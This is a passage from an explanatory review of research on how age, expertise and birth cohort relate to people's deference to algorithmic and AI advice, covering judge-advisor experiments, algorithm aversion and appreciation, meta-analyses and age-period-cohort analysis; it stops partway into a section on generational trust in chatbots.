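# Age, expertise and cohort differences in deference to algorithmic advice

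## What does it mean to defer to an algorithm, and how is it measured?

Algorithmic advice is a recommendation, estimate or prediction from a statistical model or an AI system. A person may accept, adjust or reject it. Examples include a credit score on a loan officer's screen and a chatbot's answer to a question about a rash. Some people adopt such advice almost automatically, while others barely consider it. Psychologists, computer scientists and management researchers have studied whether a person's age, expertise in the task, seniority, familiarity with AI or birth cohort (the span of years in which they were born) predicts how they respond.

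In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and showed that statistical formulas did better than human forecasters at predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations. A later review of 136 studies found that the formulas had an average advantage of about 10%. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) recount this history in *Algorithm Aversion* to introduce the puzzle of why people often still chose the human forecaster. For decades, the main worry was that people listened to algorithms too little. The opposite worry is automation bias, in which people accept a machine's suggestion instead of doing their own checking. Both matter to any organisation that relies on human oversight, where a person can check, correct or stop what an AI system does, because the system is wasted if that person rejects everything and goes unsupervised if they accept everything.

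Researchers usually call deference "reliance". Both words refer to what a person does with the advice, not what they think of it.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Researchers often measure deference with a type of experiment that psychologists first used to study how people take advice from each other. The participant is the "judge", and the source of the advice is the "advisor". AI researchers adopted the same design with a model as the advisor, in a wave of studies that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) dates to around 2020.

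The experiment has three steps. The participant sees a problem and gives a first estimate. The experimenter then shows them some advice, usually with a label stating where it came from. Finally the participant gives a second estimate, which may be the same as the first, and often earns money if it is accurate. When the answers are numbers, the researcher can work out how far the person moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

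Suppose someone looks at a photograph and guesses that the man in it weighs 200 pounds. The advice is 160, and the person settles on 180. The estimate changed by −20 pounds, and the advice differed from the first guess by −40, so the weight on advice is −20/−40, or 0.5, meaning the person moved halfway to the advice. The weight would be 0 if they had stuck to 200 and 1 if they had adopted 160.

Without the first estimate, researchers cannot tell a person who followed the advice from one who already agreed with it. The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it is unreliable when the two are close. Someone who starts at 162, hears 160 and ends at 165 gets a weight of −1.5, which has little meaning. Researchers have standard corrections for this. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, set values above 1 to 1 and values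 below 0 to 0. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment on forecasting with AI advisers, made the same correction and also dropped rounds in which the advice was within five units of the first forecast.

The method of averaging also affected the result in that experiment. The weight on advice from a personal AI was 0.41 when the researchers averaged over participants. It was 0.55 when they pooled all rounds of the same data in one regression, which gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. A weight of 0.4 in one paper and 0.55 in another may therefore reflect no difference in behaviour, so the safe comparisons are between groups within a single experiment.

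*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found that they moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. People who receive advice from one randomly chosen peer would do best, on average, to give it a weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway towards it. They usually give their own judgment more weight than the advice, a habit that Kostopoulou (2026), in *Advice taking in medical decision making*, calls egocentric discounting and ranks among the most consistent findings in the field. A low weight on algorithmic advice is therefore not evidence of hostility to algorithms, because the person may be discounting it just as people discount each other's advice.

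### Trust is not reliance

Relying on an algorithm is an act, whereas trust is an attitude, so asking people how much they trust AI would be easier than observing what they do but may not show whether they defer to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how experimenters measure trust and reliance and describes how the two can differ. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without having assessed its advice. Another may have little trust in a system but have to rely on it anyway.

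How much people say they rely on an algorithm is related to how they behave, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations, which means the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. Ratings of reliance should track behaviour more closely than ratings of trust do. People who gave lower ratings also tended to make more use of the evidence behind the AI's answers (a correlation of −0.29). One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

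The kind of trust a study measures also matters. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust in a conversational AI, and only trust in its competence predicted what people decided after talking to it. That effect was modest, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21, compared with 0.48 for people's position before the conversation. A person's general tendency to trust seems to matter even less. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier work in which this trait did not predict reliance, so its experimenters asked people for their level of trust after each decision. They hypothesised that people accept more wrong advice when their trust is high and reject more right advice when it is low.

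So if surveys show older people or doctors reporting less trust in AI than others do, that is weak evidence that they follow its advice less.

### Right advice and wrong advice

Measuring what people do is better than asking them, but how often they rely on advice doesn't show whether they were right to do so. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Discrimination is the ability to accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, and it can be high or low at almost any overall rate of acceptance.

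Suppose an AI system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80 of them. One person accepts all the advice. Another examines each case and can usually spot the system's errors.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right (80 cases)** | Correct reliance. Accepts everything: 80. Discriminates: 76 | Under-reliance. Accepts everything: 0. Discriminates: 4 |
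| **Advice is wrong (20 cases)** | Over-reliance. Accepts everything: 20. Discriminates: 4 | Correct self-reliance. Accepts everything: 0. Discriminates: 16 |

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person who accepts all of its advice also gets 80 right. A second person checks the advice carefully and accepts 80% of it, following 76 of the right recommendations and overruling 16 of the wrong ones, which gives 92 right answers. A third person also accepts 80% of the advice, but at random, following 64 of the right recommendations and overruling 4 of the wrong ones, which gives 68 right answers. The second and third people have the same acceptance rate, even though one gets 12 more answers right than the AI alone and the other gets 12 fewer.

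An experiment must also record the person's first answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only the cases in which that answer differs from the AI's advice. Each person gets two scores: how often they switched when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. This method can't detect reliance when the first answer and the advice agree, which is a real limitation because it leaves out cases in which a human overseer and an AI system make the same mistake.

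Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and found only 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when they should and not when they shouldn't. Twenty of these studies tested novices, whose results are the least relevant to questions of expertise, and two tested people with experience of the domain or of AI.

### Do people resist algorithms in general?

It would help to know how people respond to algorithms on average before asking whether older people resist them more than younger people, or experts more than novices. Researchers have disagreed about the average response for over a decade. The dispute took its present form when Dietvorst and colleagues used the term "algorithm aversion" to describe people choosing a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better.

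In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They received eight pieces of information about each past applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and forecast how well that applicant had done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. In an initial practice stage with 15 applicants, some participants saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, some made forecasts and saw their own results, some saw both, and a fourth group skipped the stage. The main measure was whether participants then chose to use their own estimates or the model's for the next ten applicants, with a dollar at stake on each. They had to pick one for all ten.

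Four more studies followed, with 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 people, and the model outperformed the humans in all five. On the admissions task, its forecasts correlated at 0.53 with the true outcomes, against 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. On a second task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Yet in each of the four studies that varied the practice stage, people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's forecasts and the human's, and for 610 of them (83%) the model was more accurate. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, a difference that was statistically significant in the 1,036-person replication but not in the 410-person study.

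The participants' confidence ratings suggest a reason. In the first study, people who had skipped the practice stage rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Confidence in their own forecasts differed much less. It was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 among people who had seen their own forecasts, which were worse than the model's, and that gap could easily be chance. People judged the model's errors more harshly than their own. Their confidence again didn't match their choices, since people who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human but still mostly bet on the human. This pattern appeared among fairly young adults, with participants averaging 21 to 24 years of age in the laboratory studies and 33 to 34 in the online ones.

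Logg and colleagues then reported what looked like the opposite, and called it "algorithm appreciation". They used the judge-advisor design and changed only the label on the advice. In Experiment 1A, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, 163 pounds. The number was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully present it either as the output of an algorithm or as the estimate of other people. Participants gave it a weight of 0.45 when the label mentioned an algorithm and 0.30 when it mentioned only people. (Older and younger participants gave the algorithm about the same weight.) The gap came up again on other tasks:

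| Experiment | Task | People | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "people" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1B | Forecast the chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 1C | Predict how one stranger would rate another as a date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 2 | Same photograph as 1A, with university participants | 154 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

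In Experiment 1D, Logg and colleagues showed 119 researchers the materials from the dating task and paid them for accurate predictions of the outcome. On average, the researchers expected participants to give the human advisers 0.14 more weight than the algorithm, but participants actually gave the algorithm more weight.

In Experiment 2, a third of the participants chose their adviser, and 39 of 52 (75%) picked the algorithm over another participant. In Experiment 3, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus on the airline-passenger task from Dietvorst and colleagues, run without the practice stage. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. In the last experiment in the series, by contrast, national security professionals heavily discounted advice from every source.

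The word "appreciation" needs two qualifications. The advice in the photograph task was nearly perfect (the true weight was 164 pounds), so every step towards it was an improvement, and the experiment could not show whether people would have followed a bad algorithm just as far. Appreciation is also relative, since participants in an additional experiment with 671 people favoured the algorithm but still badly underused it. Logg and colleagues described the human advice as one person's guess and the algorithm's advice as drawing on 314 people's guesses. They argue that the sensible weights are 0.5 for the single person and 1 for the algorithm, but participants gave them 0.24 and 0.34.

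### Why both findings can be true

Logg and colleagues argue that their results are consistent with the earlier ones, and the details of the two papers support this. The biggest difference is that Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm's track record. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were roughly indifferent. Aversion appeared after people saw it make mistakes. Many later writers omitted this qualification and cited the 2015 paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general.

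Deference also depends on whose judgment the algorithm is compared with. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly asked people to choose between the model and themselves, and people tend to overrate their own judgment. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with other people. Each team also tried the other comparison, with the expected results. In Logg and colleagues' Experiment 3, the share choosing the algorithm fell from 88% to 66% when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. In the last of Dietvorst and colleagues' five 2015 studies, people bet on the model more often against a stranger's forecasts than they had against their own. But seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it, so overrating their own judgment can't be the whole explanation.

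Measured deference also depends on which responses participants can give. Someone willing to move their estimate 45% of the way towards an algorithm's number may still keep their own number if they have to choose one or the other. That person would count as averse to algorithms in an all-or-nothing choice, but as moderately reliant on them when measured by weight on advice.

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) found some evidence that people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than from other people, but also discount it more when it is wrong. About 1,500 participants estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds and received advice that supposedly came from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, when the advice was correct, participants gave it about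 0.11 more weight if it was attributed to the algorithm, and the difference was larger for hard pictures. In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. This bad advice lost about 0.11 in weight when it was attributed to the average guess and more than 0.14 when it was attributed to the algorithm.

Two age or professional groups may differ in their measured reliance on algorithms because one has seen more algorithmic errors or has more confidence in its own judgment, rather than because of age or profession itself.

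### The 2025 meta-analyses

Two large syntheses have since pooled the experiments. Both report results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A positive value means that people favoured AI over humans.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people favour AI only when it seems more capable than a human at the task and the task doesn't seem to require treating someone as an individual. The average effect was d = 0.27 in contexts that met both conditions and d = −0.50 in all the others. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists fraud detection and sorting large datasets as examples where people favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples where they don't.

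Half of this theory is close to a truism, since it would be odd if people preferred AI where they thought it worse. The part about personal treatment is more informative. In one analysis in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation*, people were still averse to AI (d = −0.36) on tasks where it seemed capable but personal treatment seemed necessary. The supplement also shows that results vary widely between studies. Even in the most favourable contexts, with outliers removed, 80% of new results should fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so a well-run study there could still find mild aversion. The pooled studies include both the 2015 and the 2019 papers, along with work on job applicants' sense of fairness, machine-written news and driverless cars, much of which has nothing to do with taking advice.

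The second synthesis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers consumers' responses to AI. It pools 440 effects from 76,142 people over two decades of experiments. The average effect is d = −0.21, a small aversion that has weakened in recent years. Qin and colleagues report favourable and unfavourable contexts separately, while the consumer synthesis averages across them, so these findings are compatible. The two syntheses do disagree about robots. Consumers responded most negatively to AI with a physical body, whereas Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for disembodied algorithms.

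In the consumer data, whether people preferred algorithms to humans depended a good deal on whether the human was an expert. The human alternative was an expert in about four-fifths of the effects, and the average for those was −0.27. For the rest, the average was 0.01, or no preference. This fits the older dispute well, since Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation by comparing an algorithm with ordinary participants.

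The evidence on attitudes and behaviour is harder to reconcile. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger in what people said about AI than in what they did. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* describes another meta-analysis with a similar pattern, in which people preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but the preference faded when they only judged it from outside. The consumer synthesis separates feelings about AI from judgments of its competence. Aversion was strongest in feelings (−0.31), weaker in behavioural responses (−0.22) and weakest in judgments of competence (−0.11). These results may be compatible if attitudes look more favourable than behaviour when studies ask about AI's competence, and less favourable when they ask about feelings, though no one seems to have tested this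 directly. Only 67 of the 440 consumer effects came from measured behaviour, so the average of −0.21 mostly reflects what people say about AI or say they would do.

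## Do older adults follow algorithmic advice less than younger adults?

Logg and colleagues tested whether older people, who may be less familiar with algorithms than younger people, are more inclined to resist their advice. Among participants who received the "algorithm's" estimate in Experiment 1A, the photograph task, age had almost no correlation with the weight they gave it (r = −0.05, p = 0.616).

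That result doesn't rule out a sizeable age difference in either direction. It rests on about 104 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.24 to 0.14. The weights participants gave the algorithm had a standard deviation of 0.37. If their ages had a standard deviation of ten years, a true correlation of −0.24 would mean that a 70-year-old gives the algorithm about 0.36 less weight than a 30-year-old does, and a true correlation of 0.14 would mean that the 70-year-old gives it about 0.21 more. Both differences are larger than the 0.15 difference in weight between the "algorithm" and "people" labels in the same experiment.

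The data give only limited support even for those figures, because the median age in Experiment 1A was 28. The other samples were also fairly young, with medians of 31 for the song forecasts, 37 for the dating task and 21 for the university sample. The song experiment admitted only people aged 18 to 40, to make sure they knew some current music. Logg and colleagues' evidence on age therefore comes mostly from comparing people in their twenties with people in their thirties and forties.

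### How older adults treat advice in general

Older adults who ignore algorithmic advice might also ignore human advice, so it helps to know first how age affects people's use of human advice.

*The weight of advice in older age* (Bailey, Ebner and colleagues, 2021) compared 57 adults aged 18 to 37 with 56 adults aged 62 to 84. The participants lived in Sydney and estimated the weekly rent of 72 apartments in Melbourne. After each estimate, they saw a figure that supposedly came from either a Melbourne estate agent or someone with no experience of the city's rental market, then estimated again. Older adults gave the advice more weight, even though their own first estimates were better and they expressed a stronger preference for making decisions alone. The age gap was large for the novice's advice, with age group accounting for about 16% of the variation that remained after statistical controls.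 It was smaller for the agent's advice, at about 4%, and of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051).

Bailey and colleagues interpret the smaller difference between agent and novice as a sign that older people are worse at telling good advice from bad. Their experiment can't really show this, because every piece of advice was the apartment's true rent. The novice's advice was therefore as good as the agent's, and moving towards it made anyone more accurate. Older adults took less account of the label, which is different from poor discrimination as defined earlier. The groups also differed in more than age. The younger adults were undergraduates taking part for course credit, with an average age of just under 20, while nearly all the older adults were paid volunteers from the community.

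Leon, Weidemann and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making*, included middle-aged people and found no age gap. They asked 156 Australians aged 19 to 88 to guess the number of coins in 12 photographed jars. Participants then saw each jar again with their own guess and advice that was always within 5% of the true number. The researchers did not say where the advice came from.

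| | Aged 19–38 | Aged 40–64 | Aged 65–88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight on advice | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Rated accuracy of the advice (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.20 | 2.82 |
| Confidence before advice (1–5) | 2.94 | 2.78 | 2.58 |
| Confidence after advice (1–5) | 3.21 | 3.11 | 2.69 |

The correlation between age and weight on advice was 0.02, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.14 to 0.18. This is a better test than Experiment 1A because the interval is narrower and the ages span seven decades. Older participants thought the advice was less accurate (the correlation between age and perceived accuracy was −0.28), but they followed it about as much as younger participants did.

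Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2025), in *Age, Anger, and Gratitude*, ran the coin task on another 132 people aged 19 to 89 and again found no link between age and how much weight people gave the advice. The meta-analysis of 129 advice-taking datasets also found no effect of age, but Leon and colleagues point out that only one of its studies included adults over 65.

Why did the rent experiment come out differently? Leon and colleagues suggest that age differences may appear only when people know something about the adviser, as they did with the estate agent and the novice. Another possibility is that the undergraduates in the rent experiment were unusually reluctant to move, since the young adults in the coin studies were several years older on average and came from online panels. Either way, these experiments give no reason to think that older adults take less advice than younger ones. If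 they do follow algorithms less, the explanation would have to be something about algorithms. (The coin studies might even bear on that directly. Participants saw an unattributed number on a screen, and some may have assumed that a computer produced it.)

### Experiments with AI advice

Experiments on age and reliance on AI have had mixed results. In *Algorithm, expert, or both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2025) gave 216 people in the United Kingdom AI advice on medical diagnoses and football results, and paid them more for accurate answers. Reliance was 0.36 percentage points lower for each additional year of age (p = 0.017). If the trend is linear, a 40-year age difference would correspond to a difference in reliance of about 14 percentage points.

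This finding warrants caution because the average participant was 34, so the estimate again provides little evidence about people in their seventies. Age was also one of several personal characteristics that the researchers explored without a prediction, and testing several characteristics will sometimes produce a p-value of 0.017 by chance. Still, the finding doesn't contradict Experiment 1A. If the two measures of reliance are roughly comparable, a drop of 0.036 per decade is well within the interval around Logg and colleagues' correlation, which extends to a drop of about 0.09.

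*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) compared 74 adults aged 65 to 83 with 56 students aged 19 to 28, using two moral dilemmas. In the "switch" dilemma, a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the "footbridge" dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. Participants judged whether the sacrifice was appropriate. The experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against it. Participants read the argument aloud and then judged again.

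Older adults reversed their judgments more often than students did, by 39% to 23% in the switch dilemma and 41% to 32% in the footbridge dilemma. Across both dilemmas this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect only odds ratios of about 3.45 or higher, and the observed ratios were about 2.1 and 1.4. When they measured how far people moved along the six-point scale instead of counting reversals, older adults moved significantly more than students in the switch dilemma and about the same amount in the footbridge dilemma.

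It is hard to tell how much of this is deference to AI, because nobody in the experiment received the same arguments from a human, and the rent study suggests that older adults may be more easily persuaded by people too. Older adults may also have found the arguments themselves more convincing. Most participants initially approved of diverting the trolley, so ChatGPT's reply often appealed to moral rules against sacrificing someone, and older adults tend to give such rules more weight. The dilemmas have no correct answer, so a reversal can't count as over-reliance.

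These experiments do not support a general rule that older people defer less to algorithmic advice. In one experiment reliance on AI fell with age, in another older adults were somewhat easier to persuade, and in Experiment 1A there was no detectable relationship with age. All three results could be true, because accepting a prediction about a football match is a very different task from reconsidering a moral judgment after reading a page of reasons.

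### What older people say about AI

There is more evidence on stated trust, but it is no more consistent. Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, asked 1,921 people in 20 countries how likely they would be to trust and recommend algorithms in 12 imagined situations, ranging from restaurant suggestions to hiring and medical priority. Trust fell with age, and although the effect was very unlikely to be due to chance, it was tiny. Ratings were about 0.006 points lower per year of age on a scale from 0 to 5, or about 0.3 points lower over 50 years. Participants had an average age of 26 and came to the study through social media, so the older ones were a small and probably unusual group.

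Tamura and colleagues found no significant difference between older and younger participants in general trust in AI, or in distrust of it. A University of Michigan poll from February 2025 found that 46% of Americans aged 50 and over had very little or no trust in AI-generated information. The poll had no younger group for comparison, and many younger people might have given the same answer.

Even if these figures agreed, they would not show whether older adults rely less on algorithmic advice. In the coin study, older people had a lower opinion of the advice but still used it. Kornowicz and Thommes similarly found that participants preferred AI models when human experts had helped choose the input data, but did not rely more on those models' advice. In the trolley experiment, general trust in AI did not predict who changed their mind.

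### Why averages across studies don't answer the question

The consumer meta-analysis of 440 effects, which covers far more people than any of these experiments, tested whether the average age of a sample predicted people's preference between AI and humans. The estimated effect was 0.02, with a standard error of 0.07 (p = 0.81), so there was no sign that samples with a higher average age were more averse to AI.

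This is much weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. The average age across the samples was about 34, and comparing a study whose participants average 30 with one whose participants average 40 reveals little about how a 30-year-old differs from a 75-year-old. Averages also hide the spread of ages, since a sample with a mean age of 45 could be all 45-year-olds or half students and half pensioners.

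A more serious problem is that a pattern among individuals can disappear, or even reverse, in group averages. For example, older participants might rely on AI a little less than younger ones within every study, while the studies with older samples might use tasks at which AI seems especially competent, such as fraud detection. If the two effects cancelled out, the older samples would look as favourable to AI as the younger ones, and a regression on average age would find no effect even though age made a difference in every study. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is known as the ecological fallacy. To avoid it, researchers would need to pool the original records of each participant's age and behaviour across studies, with enough older people among them.

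### Working memory and mental effort

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why age might affect reliance on algorithmic advice, and not all of them predict the same effect. The most common is cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid to save mental effort, such as writing a shopping list. Working memory and processing speed decline with age, so older adults may follow algorithms more than younger adults do, contrary to the usual stereotype.

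The evidence that cognitive decline affects how older adults use advice is patchy. In the rent experiment, older people with poorer working memory rated the novice's advice as more valuable (a correlation of −0.41). But neither working memory nor fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, significantly predicted how much weight they gave to advice. The result closest to significance was a correlation of −0.26 between fluid intelligence and weight on the novice's advice. With only about 55 older people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.49 to zero, so a moderate effect remains possible. In the first coin study, the correlation between fluid intelligence and weight on advice was −0.03. However, the older participants in that study scored as well as the younger ones, so the sample was poorly suited to studying cognitive decline.

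Tamura and colleagues tested cognition most thoroughly, with a full intelligence test on a separate day. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed their judgment scored lower on nine of the ten subtests than those who did not. Lower age-adjusted IQ was also associated with reversal in a regression that included participants of all ages. There was no such link in the switch dilemma. This fits poorly with the offloading account. If declining cognition caused older adults to change their minds more, the link should also appear in the switch dilemma, where the age gap was larger.

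By contrast, in Experiment 1A of Logg and colleagues' series, people who were better with numbers gave the algorithm more weight (a correlation of 0.21). The experiment found no such relationship for advice from people. Numeracy is different from working memory, but the result suggests that people may follow an algorithm because they understand why it is likely to be right, and not only to save mental effort.

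A direct test would vary mental load and measure whether older adults respond more strongly. Leon, Weidemann and Bailey tried something close to this in the second coin study. They asked some participants to recall an event that had made them angry, expecting older people to spend effort calming down and so rely more on the advice. Recalling the event did not make people angrier, so the study could not test this prediction.

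### Confidence

People who doubt their own judgment have more reason to accept advice, so older adults should take more advice than younger adults if confidence falls with age, and less if it rises.

Confidence seems to matter for individuals, but it explains differences between age groups poorly. In the trolley experiment, people who were less sure of their first judgment were more likely to reverse it in the switch dilemma, and an exploratory analysis of the first coin study also linked lower confidence to greater weight on advice. In the second coin study, however, older people were less confident than younger people both before and after the advice, but didn't follow it more. In the trolley experiment, older people were more confident than the students, averaging 3.70 against 2.86 on a five-point scale in the switch dilemma, yet they changed their judgments more, the opposite of what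 confidence alone would predict.

The direction of the age difference probably depends on the task. Decades of experience may make people more confident in their moral judgments without helping them estimate how many coins are in a jar. It is therefore risky to generalize an age difference from one kind of decision to another, even if it was measured well.

### Experience with technology

Familiarity with the technology is the most intuitive explanation, but it is hard to separate from age in experiments. Among Tamura and colleagues' participants, 84% of the students had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, compared with 12% of the older adults. Experience did not predict who reversed their judgment, and in the switch dilemma the age difference remained after the researchers controlled for experience. But only nine older adults had any experience, and the researchers asked only whether participants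 had ever used such a system. With so little overlap between the groups, statistical adjustment can do little to separate the effects of age and experience. The older adults may have followed the advice to save effort, or because they were impressed by a technology that most of them had never used.

Familiarity matters far more than age for stated trust. In the 20-country survey, each additional point of self-rated familiarity with algorithms, data and AI, on a scale from 0 to 5, raised trust by about 0.55, as much as the survey's model would attribute to an age difference of nearly 90 years. If older people trust algorithms less because they know them less well, this comparison slightly understates the age difference that an employer or designer would see, because the model holds familiarity constant. The comparison also doesn't show whether any lack of familiarity comes from growing old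 or from having been born before the technology existed.

### Noticing when advice fails

The last explanation is that older adults may notice an adviser's mistakes less readily, or forget them sooner. They might then follow a bad adviser for longer, and so look more deferential when deference does harm.

Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2024), in *Older adults' decision-making following bad advice*, tested this with a card game, but the advice did not come from an algorithm. The 54 older adults (aged 60 to 83) and 59 younger adults (aged 17 to 39) each drew 100 cards from four decks, winning or losing play money with each card. Two of the decks, A and B, lose money in the long run. In deck A, half the cards carry a moderate loss. In deck B, every card pays $100, but one in ten also costs $1,250, for a net loss of $250 per ten cards. Some participants received written advice to always choose deck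 A, some were advised to always choose deck B, and the rest received no advice.

At first, people given bad advice drew more often from whichever deck the instructions recommended. By the fourth block of 20 cards, they chose the losing decks no more often than people given no advice. Older adults drew from the losing decks slightly more often overall, but the bad advice did not affect them significantly more than younger adults. People of all ages took longer to abandon deck B than deck A, which suggests that people may follow an adviser longer when its errors are rare but large than when they are frequent but small.

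This is some evidence against the idea that older adults are especially slow to give up on a failing adviser. It is not strong evidence, because each of the three conditions had only about 18 older adults. Participants also saw the result of every card immediately, whereas a person who accepts a wrong credit score or diagnosis from an AI system may not discover the mistake for months.

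## Do age gaps come from ageing or from birth cohort?

A 70-year-old in a 2026 experiment on algorithmic advice differs from a 25-year-old in at least two ways. The older person has had 45 more years over which memory, confidence and habits could change. They were also born in 1956 and were nearly 40 before many people used the web, whereas the 25-year-old grew up with it.

An age effect is a change that comes with getting older, and a cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times. A period effect changes people of all ages at about the same time, as the spread of chatbots may have done. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, uses obesity as an example. People may put on weight as they get older (age), everyone may put on weight as a society's diet gets fattier (period), and people brought up on healthier food may keep the habit all their lives (cohort).

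### Why one survey cannot separate them

A person's birth year is the survey year minus their age, to within a year. In a 2026 survey, everyone aged 25 was born in about 2001 and everyone aged 65 in about 1961. Age and birth year therefore carry the same information, and no statistical method can separate their contributions to a gap from that survey alone. Following a single cohort for decades doesn't solve the problem either, because its members age as the calendar years pass, which mixes the effects of ageing with those of everything else that changed over the same period.

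In a hypothetical example, 25-year-olds in 2026 give algorithmic advice a weight of 0.45 and 65-year-olds give it 0.35, with the weight falling steadily by 0.0025 per year of age. The table shows the expected weights 20 years later if the gap comes entirely from ageing, and if it comes entirely from birth cohort.

| Group | Weight in 2026 | Weight in 2046 if ageing explains the gap | Weight in 2046 if cohort explains the gap |
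|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1961 (65, then 85) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Born 1981 (45, then 65) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Born 2001 (25, then 45) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Born 2021 (25 in 2046) | – | 0.45 | 0.50, if the trend continues |

An employer's staff, if spread evenly between ages 25 and 65, would give advice an average weight of 0.40 in 2026 under either explanation. If ageing explains the gap, the average is still 0.40 in 2046. People defer less as they get older, but new recruits start at the same weight as earlier ones did, so the average changes only if the age mix does. If cohort explains the gap, the average rises to 0.45 as older people retire, and the 45-year-olds who supervise AI systems in 2046 give advice as much weight as they did when they were new recruits in 2026. Whether that would be a problem depends on how well they can tell right advice from wrong, which the weight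 doesn't measure.

A second survey in 2046 could rule out ageing alone as the explanation, but it could not establish that birth year matters. Ageing alone could not explain a result of 0.50 for 25-year-olds and 0.40 for 65-year-olds, but ageing combined with better AI could. Suppose ageing lowers the weight by 0.0025 a year while improvements in AI raise it by 0.0025 a year for everybody. By 2046, people born in 2001 would have lost 0.05 by getting older and gained 0.05 from better AI, leaving them at 0.45. The new 25-year-olds would be at 0.50. Every figure in the last column would be the same, even though birth year has no effect.

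The two explanations still predict different outcomes. If AI stopped improving in 2046, the weight that people born in 2001 give to algorithmic advice would fall to 0.40 by 2066 under the explanation that combines ageing with better AI, but would stay at 0.45 if it were a lasting trait of their cohort.

Bell sets out the general problem with a regression:

outcome = β₀ + β_A × age + β_P × period + β_C × cohort + residual

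Because age equals period minus cohort, a researcher can add any number v to β_A and β_C, subtract it from β_P, and get the same predictions. In the example, the cohort explanation has slopes of 0 for age, 0 for period and +0.0025 for cohort. Setting v to −0.0025 changes these to −0.0025, +0.0025 and 0, which is the combination of ageing and better AI. Bell calls the full set of equally good answers the "line of solutions". Repeated surveys can rule out every answer off this line, but choosing among the rest requires an assumption from outside the data.

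Some statistical models make this assumption implicitly. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) combines three national surveys from 2011 to 2022, far more data than most AI research has. Its model treats age as a curve, gives each survey wave its own level and lets five-year birth cohorts vary randomly around a common average. Because cohorts modelled this way have no built-in trend, the model tends to attribute a steady drift across birth years to age or period instead.

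This problem affects only straight-line trends. Researchers with repeated surveys can identify a curve or a sudden change, such as a dip in trust among people born in particular years, because they can see whether it stays at the same age or follows a birth cohort as it ages. They can't do this with a single survey.

### Does generation explain trust in chatbots better than age?

In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) tried to separate generation from age using a single survey of 1,485 US adults. They compared 352 members of Gen Z (aged 18 to 26), 375 Millennials (27 to 42), 378 members of Gen X (43 to 57) and 380 Baby Boomers (58 to 77).

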